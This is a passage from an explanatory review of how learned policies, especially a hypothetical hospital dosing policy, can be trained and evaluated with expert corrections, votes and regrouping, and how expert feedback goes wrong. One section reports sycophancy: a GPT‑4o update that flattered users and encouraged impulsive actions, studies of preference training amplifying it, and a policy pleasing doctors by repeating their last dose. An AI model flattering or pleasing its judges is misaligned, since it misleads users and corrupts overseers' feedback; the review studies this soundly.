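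Their method, ICoPro, repeats three steps. The program first acts and collects some corrections. It then trains on all the corrections so far, until it reproduces them with a preset accuracy. For each corrected state *s*, where the labeller chose action *a_L*, training reduces the loss

$$\max_a\,[Q(s,a) + \ell(a)] - Q(s,a_L)$$

Here *Q* is the program's estimate of an action's value, and ℓ is 0 for the labeller's action and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose the doctor in the dosing example replaces a high dose with a low one. If *Q* is 0.6 for the low dose and 0.7 for the high dose, and the margin is 0.1, the loss is (0.7 + 0.1) − 0.6 = 0.2. The loss is zero only when *Q* for the low dose is at least 0.1 higher than for every alternative.

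In the third step, the program learns from the proxy reward while continuing to train on the corrections, which helps keep it from unlearning them. For states without a correction, it also trains on the action that a recent copy of the policy prefers. This keeps the policy from drifting and reduces the number of corrections it needs.

In the main tests, the labellers were programs that had already learned the task, though not perfectly. They corrected at most 1 per cent of the steps taken by the program in training. The table shows average scores in five Atari games with the higher of two limits on corrections.

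| Game | Proxy reward only | Corrections only, better of two methods | ICoPro, using both | Simulated labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 | 3,540 |

ICoPro usually did better with both corrections and a proxy reward than with either alone, and in Seaquest it outscored its teacher. In Alien, adding the proxy reward to the corrections did not help. With fewer corrections, ICoPro's average score in Boxing hardly changed, but its results varied far more between runs.

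The simulated labellers also made errors in some tests. ICoPro performed well when less than a quarter of the corrections were random, and when half were random it did much better than the labellers. But these labellers could still identify the action that most needed correcting, because they compared their own value estimates for every step in a stretch. A person watching the same stretch might correct a conspicuous mistake that hardly matters. In most cases, ICoPro also overcame the errors of weaker labellers that chose badly both which step to correct and which action to suggest.

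A small study with real people used fewer than 500 corrections per task. In a motorway simulation where the proxy reward only penalised crashes, people taught the car to overtake at high speed. It crashed in 22 per cent of episodes, compared with 41 per cent for a program that only imitated the same corrections. In Seaquest, people taught the submarine to rescue divers, which the proxy did not properly reward. It saved an average of 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for imitation alone and 1.9 for the simulated labeller.

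The proxy reward is a form of prior knowledge, since someone supplies it before training. ICoPro therefore gives some evidence that prior knowledge and feedback work well together, because they tend to be wrong in different situations. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the corrections with rules the same people could have written in advance.

### Instructions and demonstrations from people

Zhu tested two methods that combine written knowledge with demonstrations. The first, KIM, builds a policy from an expert's explanation in a single step, and the second, INTERPRET, refines the policy over several rounds. KIM's policy for landing a spacecraft had only 15 parameters to learn from the demonstrations. Its success rate was at least 20 per cent higher than a similarly sized neural network's with the same demonstrations, and at least 7 per cent higher than that of a network 25 times as large.

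In the landing test, a program supplied the demonstrations and the explanation described that program's strategy, so the two matched unusually well. In the racing test, a researcher both explained how to drive and recorded the laps, mistakes included, which was closer to ordinary teaching. KIM learned to drive well from as few as two laps. With ten, it averaged 922 points, slightly more than the researcher's 913. When Zhu added random errors to the car's controls, KIM kept about 65 per cent of its reward, while the neural network lost much more.

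These results favour knowledge given in advance when demonstrations are few or imperfect. The explanation identifies which features matter, so the learner doesn't copy every incidental detail of the recorded driving. It also covers dangers that the recordings may not show because careful drivers avoid them. The neural network sometimes lost control after steering too sharply while accelerating, but the researcher had told KIM to steer less at high speed.

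INTERPRET gave similar results with people who had no special expertise. Zhu analysed 34 participants in two equal groups, who used a game controller to teach a simulated car. One group gave instructions and demonstrations, and the other gave only demonstrations. Both could watch the car drive, see where it failed and add or delete demonstrations before retraining it.

The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the track used for teaching. But the group with instructions needed 44 per cent less demonstration data, and its cars were faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and with errors in the controls. The instructions averaged only 55 tokens (words or parts of words) per person. When Zhu let the language model design the policy without the participants' instructions, the policy did worse in every test, so the participants had contributed something the model could not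 supply by itself.

This is better evidence about people than most studies provide, but it doesn't show that late instructions are better than early ones. Both groups taught the car over several rounds, and nobody had to write all their instructions before seeing it drive. In the instruction group, each new version of the policy was about 1.2 units faster on average, compared with a typical final speed of about 50. Some of that gain probably came from feedback on the car's mistakes, and some from extra demonstrations and practice with the controller.

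Participants were also poor judges of what the car had learned. Those who gave instructions rated their cars higher on the familiar track, though the measured speeds there were similar. Their cars had a significant advantage on new tracks, which they did not expect. A doctor who reviews a policy's recommendations for familiar patients may likewise be poor at predicting what it will recommend for unusual ones.

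### Corrections that a program turns into rules

An expert's time is better spent if each correction also applies to later cases. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*. Their system, FD-SCoPE, answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. Some answers have to be inferred from the table, such as which molecule a drug targets.

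The system groups corrected answers by type and asks a language model to write a short program that reproduces them. When there are enough different examples, it holds back 30 per cent of them for testing and accepts the program only if it matches at least 90 per cent of the answers. It then uses the program for later questions of the same type.

The researchers used 299 questions for feedback and kept 1,201 for testing. The feedback produced 24 programs, and the average test score rose from 77.9 to 84.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 that reflects both wrong and missing values. In a separate test, they took corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1 to 90.5 per cent, so the system had not just memorized answers.

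The gains were uneven. On questions about dosing schedules, the score rose from 21 to 93, but scores for 20 of the 31 question types changed by less than one point. For questions about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels in tumours, the score fell from 100 to 5.9 because the system reused a program written for a neighbouring type. There were only 17 of these questions, so the failure lowered the overall average by about 1.3 points and would be easy to miss. The system had in effect merged two question types that needed different programs, which an expert could have fixed with a split.

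A program supplied the reference answers, so nobody corrected answers by hand, and no clinician used the system. The experiment therefore shows that correct feedback can carry over to new questions, but it doesn't measure how long clinicians would take to give that feedback. The task also involves looking things up, and one answer doesn't affect the next, unlike in dosing, where each dose affects the patient's later condition.

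*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) reports a similar benefit from human feedback to a robot. Its system, MEMO, stores people's corrections, groups related ones and uses a language model to condense each group into general advice. It also drops corrections that conflict with code that has already worked. As the store grew, the robot's first-attempt success rate rose from about 30 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

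This result and the improvement from live votes in Suhr and Artzi's card game are more encouraging for the dosing example than simulated results would be. But in both cases people could see whether the program had succeeded, whereas a doctor who upvotes a dose usually cannot see what would have happened with a different one.

### Judging a treatment policy from old records

Researchers can test a game-playing policy by letting it play and counting the points, but a hospital can't safely test a new treatment policy on patients. Researchers instead use past patients' records to estimate how well the policy would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation. Both this and learning a policy from the records are hard because the records contain outcomes only for the treatments that doctors chose.

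One common method gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, give the weight for a patient with *T* decisions as

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The fraction divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would. Suppose the policy always recommends the low dose, while doctors choose it half the time. Each match doubles the patient's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. With a decision every four hours, only 1 patient in 64 would receive treatment that matches the policy for a whole day, so a hospital with 60 records could expect about one such patient.

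The effective sample size expresses how much evidence the weighted records contain:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 8, the effective sample size is 17²/73, or about 4. The ten records provide roughly as much information as four equally weighted ones would.

Large databases do not remove the problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients in South Korea. Weighting left an effective sample of about 94 patients, or 0.21 per cent of the total. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward if the new policy made every decision. This method uses all the records, but it has little data to support its predictions for treatments that doctors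 rarely gave to similar patients.

By this method, the new policy seemed slightly better than the doctors. When the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, the estimated gain was 0.0101, and the probability of a gain that large arising by chance was 0.0002. But the reward depended on patients' disability three months later, which largely reflects how ill they were on arrival. Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and also do worse, so the effect of the illness can appear in a model as an effect of the treatment.

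Rhee corrected for this by predicting each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival and rewarding only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The estimated gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. With disability after one year as the outcome, the gain fell from 0.0133 to slightly below zero. A hospital that ran only the standard calculation could have wrongly concluded that the policy improved outcomes.

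The same caution applies to the sepsis treatment policy that Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluate in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. A language model proposes doses that doctors might give, and a second program picks the one with the best predicted outcome. They estimate that the policy beats doctors by 0.214 on their reward scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). But they acknowledge that weights multiplied over a whole stay can become concentrated on a few patients, and that the records may not cover every dose the policy selects. Their main estimate combines weighted records with a model of outcomes, so it depends heavily on that model wherever few records match the policy.

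Pei and colleagues found that a second evaluation method also favoured their policy. Zhao warns against reading too much into such agreement, because different methods can share mistaken assumptions. If the records leave out something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, every method may be wrong in the same direction.

Researchers can make evaluation more reliable by keeping the new policy close to what doctors already do. Matsson and colleagues use a decision tree to sort patients into groups that received similar treatment, and let the policy choose only among the most common treatments in each group. They estimated that such policies did better on average than current practice for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, while their estimates for ordinary reinforcement-learning policies varied too much to be useful. However, the restricted policy can never recommend a good treatment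 that doctors seldom use.

Expert feedback can make the estimate of a policy's value more precise without making the policy better for patients. If doctors downvote unusual doses, the policy moves closer to normal practice and more of the records match it. A hospital should therefore compare policies before and after feedback on effective sample size as well as estimated survival. It should not count agreement with past doctors as proof of improvement, particularly if the same doctors gave the feedback.

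Experts can also help evaluate a policy by estimating what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. *CANDOR* (Mandyam and Tang, 2024) found that imperfect estimates can make an evaluation worse than using none. The safest approach it tested used the estimates only to train the model of outcomes and left them out of the weighted records. Because experts are expensive, *APRIL* (Mandyam, 2025) replaced them with language models, whose estimates improved most evaluations up to a point. If the doctor who shaped a policy also supplied the missing outcomes, the evaluation would partly repeat that doctor's opinion, so the hospital should give the two jobs to different people.

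Some medical evidence supports supplying expert knowledge before training. *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations* examines remote monitoring of young people with type 1 diabetes, where the number of patients is limited. It reports that policies improved when clinicians' knowledge determined how the system described patients and possible actions. This is similar to choosing the situation groups before training. Merges and splits would let clinicians revise those groups later, but the study did not test such revisions.

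### The missing trial

No published study appears to have tested upvotes, downvotes, merges and splits together on one learned policy. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, by Milani, Zhang and colleagues, is one of the closest. It collects people's preferences about readable policies during training, but those preferences are not direct instructions to merge or split groups.

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can split learned categories. If a user wants a robot to pick up the red cube first, a vision-language model can split "pick" into "pick red cube" and "pick blue cube". The robot followed such preferences 70.9 per cent of the time in simulation and 92.5 per cent in the real world. But the changes come after training, and the user only states a goal, while the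 model decides where to split.

A trial of all four signals should begin in a simulator, where researchers can measure how well each policy really does. They could produce sets of 60, 600 and 6,000 patient records, with random errors in some sets and systematic ones in others, such as blank fluid entries on night shifts. Each doctor would then spend the same amount of time, including reading, in one of five groups:

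| Group | What the doctors do |
|---|---|
| Early rules | Write rules before seeing any policy |
| Late rules | Write rules after seeing what the policy recommends |
| Votes | Upvote and downvote recommendations |
| Grouping | Request merges and splits |
| All four signals | Vote, merge and split as they see fit |

The late-rules group matters because early rules differ from votes in both form and timing. If late rules did as well as votes, the benefit would come from the expert seeing the policy's mistakes. If votes did better than early rules but late rules did not, the form of the feedback would be the more likely explanation. None of the experiments with RAEL, ICoPro or INTERPRET separates the effect of form from that of timing.

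The researchers would also need a policy trained without feedback, and one trained with as many random merges and splits as the doctors requested. A merge can improve estimates from sparse data by pooling records, even when the person requesting it knows no medicine, so only a gain over random merges would show that the doctors' knowledge had helped.

A simulated teacher could help to choose the settings, but real doctors are needed to measure how long they take and how many mistakes they make. Hussonnois and colleagues found that their own labels and a simulated teacher's labels led to broadly similar sets of skills, even though the two sets of labels often disagreed. Doctors' requests to merge or split groups might be much harder to simulate, because they depend on medical reasons that are not in the records.

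Recruiting enough doctors would be a serious obstacle. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need about 63 doctors in each group, or 315 altogether. With 17 people per group, as in Zhu's study, they could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. Fewer doctors would be enough if each worked on several policies for different diseases, but they would have to write all their early rules before they learned from the other tasks what kinds of mistakes to expect.

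A policy that did well in the simulator would still need testing in a hospital. Zhao recommends moving gradually from simulation and outside data to silent deployment, in which the program makes recommendations that doctors do not see, and then to limited use and a controlled trial. To confirm that splitting group E raises survival from 63 to 73 per cent, the hospital would need about 340 patients from that group with the split policy and as many without it. If a fifth of all patients belong to group E, testing this one split would require around 3,400 admissions.

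## What happens when the expert's feedback is wrong or inconsistent?

Even if feedback improves a policy on average, some votes, merges and splits will be wrong. The kind of mistake determines how much harm it does and what the hospital can do about it.

### Four kinds of error

A slip is a random mistake, such as a click on the wrong button. Drift is a gradual change in one expert's standards as the expert gets tired or comes to expect more. Experts can also disagree, for example because one is more cautious than the others. Or they may all share a mistaken belief, perhaps learned from the same textbook.

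Asking again, or asking more people, reduces only some of these errors. Suppose *m* doctors each estimate *n* times how many patients in a group would survive on a certain dose, and the learner averages their answers. Let σ be the typical size of a slip, τ the typical difference between one doctor's opinion and the average opinion, and *b* the error that all the doctors share. If the slips and personal differences are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

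$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

Repeating the question shrinks only the last term. Adding doctors shrinks the last two, but neither changes *b*². The table uses slips of 20 percentage points, personal differences of 10 and a shared error of either 0 or 10.

| Who answers | Typical error, no shared mistake | Typical error, shared mistake of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor, once | 22 points | 24 points |
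| One doctor, ten times | 12 points | 15 points |
| Ten doctors, once each | 7 points | 12 points |
| A hundred doctors, once each | 2 points | 10 points |

More votes can also make the learner confident in a mistake the experts share, because the policy-shaping formula treats each vote as independent evidence. If ten doctors upvote the same wrong dose and the learner assumes that each is right 80 per cent of the time, the formula gives a 99.9999 per cent probability that the dose is right.

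Drift does not fit the formula, because it depends on when the doctor answers. Asking one doctor ten times in a row may increase drift by tiring the doctor. Asking more doctors helps if their standards shift in different directions, but they may all become stricter as the policy improves.

### Comparing scores given seconds apart

One remedy for drift is to compare only judgements that an expert made at nearly the same time. Ji and Chen (2025) tested this in *Pref-GUIDE* on recorded feedback from 50 people who had each watched a program learn three games: bowling, finding treasure and hide-and-seek. Each person scored the program's behaviour continuously from −1 to 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten in the other games.

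The same person often gave very different scores to similar-looking moments. Ji and Chen attribute this to changing standards, since people may praise a program for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. However, their plots do not show when people gave each score, so slips and lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

Their method takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records a tie. It then trains a model to give each stretch of behaviour a reward *r*, so that the probability of preferring stretch A to stretch B is

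$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Suppose someone scores a good move 0.6 and a poor one 0.2 in the first minute, but scores the same moves 0.1 and −0.3 nine minutes later. In the raw scores, the early poor move ranks above the late good one, and a model trained on them would learn from that error. Comparisons between scores given at about the same time put the good move first in both cases, because the change in standards lowers both scores equally.

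To handle differences between people, Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. The models then voted on every pair, and the share of votes for each side became the training label for a final model. The program kept learning from these rewards after the people had left, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games.

With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the comparisons worked better than raw scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than raw scores in the treasure game unless the models voted. Voting gave the best results in every game for both groups. Performance fell when the researchers removed the five-second limit on comparisons, which is better evidence of drift than the plots are.

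In the treasure game and hide-and-seek, the voting method beat a reward based on distances and the area explored, which experts had designed in advance. But the voting method took more than eight hours of people's attention per game, and the experiment does not show how good a reward the experts could have designed in the same time.

### Estimating how reliable each expert is

Voting gives every expert equal weight, although some make fewer mistakes than others. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* extends policy shaping to several trainers and estimates a separate consistency *C* for each. An upvote multiplies the odds that an action is right by *C*/(1 − *C*). The experiments simulated four trainers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which give multipliers of 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43. One upvote from the best trainer therefore counts as much as about five from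 the third. An upvote from the worst trainer lowers the odds that the action is right, because that trainer is usually wrong.

The learner does not know at the start how consistent each trainer is. It estimates which actions are right from the votes and its own experience, then estimates each trainer's consistency from how often their votes match those estimates. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

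In a small game based on Pac-Man, learners that assumed a consistency of 0.8 did poorly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Learners that estimated the value did well in every case, though learners given the true value did slightly better. The researchers also tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The table shows the share of time that three virtual patients had healthy blood glucose, averaged over all of training.

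| Virtual patient | No votes | Votes on random actions | Votes on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Votes helped a great deal even though one of the four trainers was wrong 70 per cent of the time. But all four trainers were modelled on the same program and differed only in how often they randomly departed from its choices, so the test didn't include mistakes that trainers share.

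A shared mistake could make this method underrate the one expert who is right. Suppose four doctors hold the same false belief and a fifth disagrees. If the records contain little evidence on the question, the learner will rate the fifth doctor by agreement with the other four. Its estimate of that doctor's consistency may fall below 0.5, in which case it will treat the doctor's correct votes as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Estimates of clinicians' skill from their overrides have a similar weakness. A single value of *C* also cannot describe a doctor who is excellent on heart failure and weak on kidney disease.

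### Using feedback only to guide exploration

Another approach is to limit what a wrong answer can affect. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) did this in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* with a system called HuGE (Human Guided Exploration). People pick which of two situations that a robot has reached is closer to the goal. From these answers, the system learns which situations look promising. The robot returns to one of them, moves at random for a while and records what happens.

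The policy learns only from recordings of the robot's attempts. If the robot tries to open a microwave but opens a cabinet instead, the system relabels the attempt as a successful example of opening a cabinet. Over time the robot learns how to reach many situations, including the one its users wanted. A wrong answer from a user sends the robot to explore somewhere unhelpful, but what it learns there about the effects of its actions is still true.

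In a simulated set of four rooms, adding random errors to the answers slowed learning, but the robot still found the goal. Torne and colleagues also collected 2,678 answers from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, who helped a simulated robot arm open three things in a kitchen. The arm learned faster from these answers than from the researchers' simulated ones. Systems that learned a reward from people's comparisons failed on most of the simulated tasks, because errors in that reward could trap the policy far from the goal.

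HuGE could in principle work despite a shared mistake about how to reach a goal, since the robot tests routes itself. The researchers tested random errors, though, and a consistent mistake might delay the robot for much longer. The method also needs a correctly specified goal and an environment where random exploration is harmless. A hospital could use doctors' votes this way to decide which doses to try first in a simulator, but not on patients.

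### Wrong merges and splits

The clustering methods described earlier mostly assume that the expert never asks for a wrong merge or split. In *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe instead assume that each reply is correct with probability *p*, which must be above one half, and otherwise can be anything, including deliberately misleading.

Their program gives every possible grouping of the records a weight, starting at 1. It proposes a grouping chosen so that, whatever the expert requests, the groupings that agree with the request hold at most half of the total weight. It then multiplies the weight of each grouping that agrees by *p* and the weight of the rest by 1 − *p*. A wrong request therefore makes the right grouping less likely but doesn't rule it out.

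With *p* at 0.8, each round cuts the total weight at least in half on average. The right grouping keeps 80 per cent of its weight after a correct reply and 20 per cent after a wrong one, which works out at about 61 per cent per round. Its share of the total therefore grows by a factor of at least 1.2 per round. If there are *N* possible groupings and the hospital accepts a probability δ of failure, the expected number of requests is at most

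$$\frac{1 - \delta}{1 - H(p)}\,\log_2 N \;+\; o(\log N) \;+\; O\!\left(\log^2 \tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a reply is correct. The second term grows more slowly than log *N*, and the third depends on how small a risk of failure the hospital will accept.

The bound also requires a network linking all the possible groupings, in which every correct request leads to a grouping on a shortest path to the target. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that merges and splits can meet this condition. If the target has at most *k* groups, each chosen from *M* candidates, log₂ *N* is at most *k* log₂ *M*.

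In the dosing example, suppose that two yes-or-no conditions define each of the six groups. With 20 features there are 760 candidates for each group, so *k* log₂ *M* is about 57. Ignoring the smaller terms and the factor 1 − δ, the doctor would need to make up to:

- 57 requests with no mistakes
- 108 if one request in ten is wrong
- 206 if one in five is wrong
- nearly 2,000 if two in five are wrong

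At two minutes each, 206 requests would take almost seven hours. Like Balcan and Blum's algorithms, the program can also rearrange every group after each request.

The guarantee depends on the doctor's mistakes being independent. At the end, the program shows the doctor each of the most likely groupings repeatedly, and accepts one if at least half of the replies say it is correct. With *p* at 0.8 and δ at 5 per cent, it would show each one at least 26 times. Repetition corrects slips, but not a mistaken belief that the doctor holds consistently.

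### Policies that learn to please their judges

Feedback can also go wrong when experts approve of things for bad reasons. In language models, this often appears as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are mistaken.

In one well-known case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

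OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the votes had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

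OpenAI's checks before release shared the same weakness as the training, because they also relied on approval. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

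OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the votes, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed. Later experiments suggest that approval is only part of the explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three openly documented models. Before training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had afterwards. Preference training increased it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies had disagreed about whether models are sycophantic before preference training.

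People's votes somewhat favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies. The winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4 per cent of cases and less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, a gap of 8.6 points. When users had made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points. In a data set designed to capture diverse values, with annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points. The gap therefore depends heavily on who votes and what the researchers ask of them.

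Training can amplify a small preference. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy grows when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's replies flatter the user, but 20 per cent of its highest-rewarded replies do. Training the model to produce only replies like the highest-rewarded ones will make it flatter users twice as often.

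Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related mechanism by training a small model with an automated judge. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. None of these experiments trained a model on live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so they do not reproduce what happened to GPT‑4o.

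Even without using words, a dosing policy could please the doctors who judge it. If it can see what a doctor last prescribed, it may earn that doctor's upvote by recommending the same dose again, whether or not the dose is working. The hospital could hide the last prescription from the policy while collecting votes, but the policy may need it to choose a safe dose. It would be simpler to collect votes from doctors who have not treated the patient.

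### Can experts tell whether their feedback helped?

An expert who notices that a correction has made the policy worse can withdraw the correction. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people notice. Its 280 online participants, who were not experts, watched a program collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. After each of five rounds, most participants compared the old and new policies and chose which to keep.

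Among participants who had to accept every update, the new policy was better than the old one 74 per cent of the time on the board they had corrected. Averaged over 18 different boards, it was better only 65 per cent of the time. A correction can therefore improve the policy on the case the expert is correcting but make it worse on others.

Participants often missed that damage. When an update made the policy worse across the 18 boards, participants who saw the old and new policies on the board they had corrected chose the better one only 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. Participants who instead saw the policies on a board where the two policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Yet those who saw the board they had corrected were more likely to say that the demonstration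 helped them understand the effect of their feedback.

A hospital should therefore show doctors patients other than the ones they corrected. It could not copy the more successful display exactly, because Solomon and colleagues found the most revealing board using the true scores of both policies. If the hospital knew those scores for its patients, it would not need the doctor's opinion. It could instead pick patients for whom the old and new policies recommend very different doses, though very different doses do not always lead to very different outcomes.

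### Sound actions that experts reject

Experts may also reject an action because it is unfamiliar. Torne and colleagues point out that people may not know the best solution to a task, but none of the researchers discussed here measured how often experts reject sound actions.

These mistakes are easy to overlook because most unusual recommendations from a policy trained on sparse data are probably wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of them are sound, and doctors downvote 95 per cent of the bad ones and 60 per cent of the sound ones. About 86 per cent of the downvotes are then correct, so the doctors seem reliable, but the policy loses most of its useful discoveries.

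A downvote can mean "I know this is harmful" or "I have never seen anyone do this", so the hospital should ask the doctor for the reason, as it should for overrides. Either way, the doctor should be able to stop the dose from reaching a patient. But if the doctor has only never seen the treatment used, the hospital could list the recommendation for further study instead of training the policy against it.

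### What tests and outcomes can settle

A hospital can measure slips without knowing the right answers by showing doctors some cases twice. If a doctor makes independent errors on yes-or-no questions at a rate *e*, the two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A doctor who changes 32 per cent of the answers is therefore probably wrong about 20 per cent of the time. If most of the changes go in one direction, such as from upvote to downvote, the cause is more likely to be drift. The hospital can measure disagreement between doctors by giving several of them the same cases. None of these checks reveals a shared mistake, since doctors who are all wrong in the same way agree with themselves and with each other.

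The hospital needs data on outcomes to find out whether its doctors are wrong. Suppose they believe that patients with heart failure need the high dose, and they downvote the low one. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of these patients survive on the high dose and 60 per cent on the low dose. A randomised trial with about 42 patients on each dose would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. About one in 15 patients admitted has heart failure, so the hospital would need about 1,260 admissions to fill the trial. Smaller differences would take far longer to detect, and doctors might reasonably refuse to take part if they were convinced that one dose was dangerous.

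Outcomes are easier to get from old records, but those records contain almost none for a dose that doctors have always avoided. Testing a policy on records held back from training can show whether it has merely memorised the others, but can't supply the missing outcomes. The most informative records may come from hospitals that treat similar patients with different doses.

Experts can disagree without either being mistaken, because they may value outcomes differently. One doctor may upvote the dose with the best survival rate, while another prefers a dose that saves slightly fewer patients but leaves fewer survivors with kidney damage. They can use outcome data to measure each effect, but the hospital still has to decide how much each matters and write that decision into the reward.
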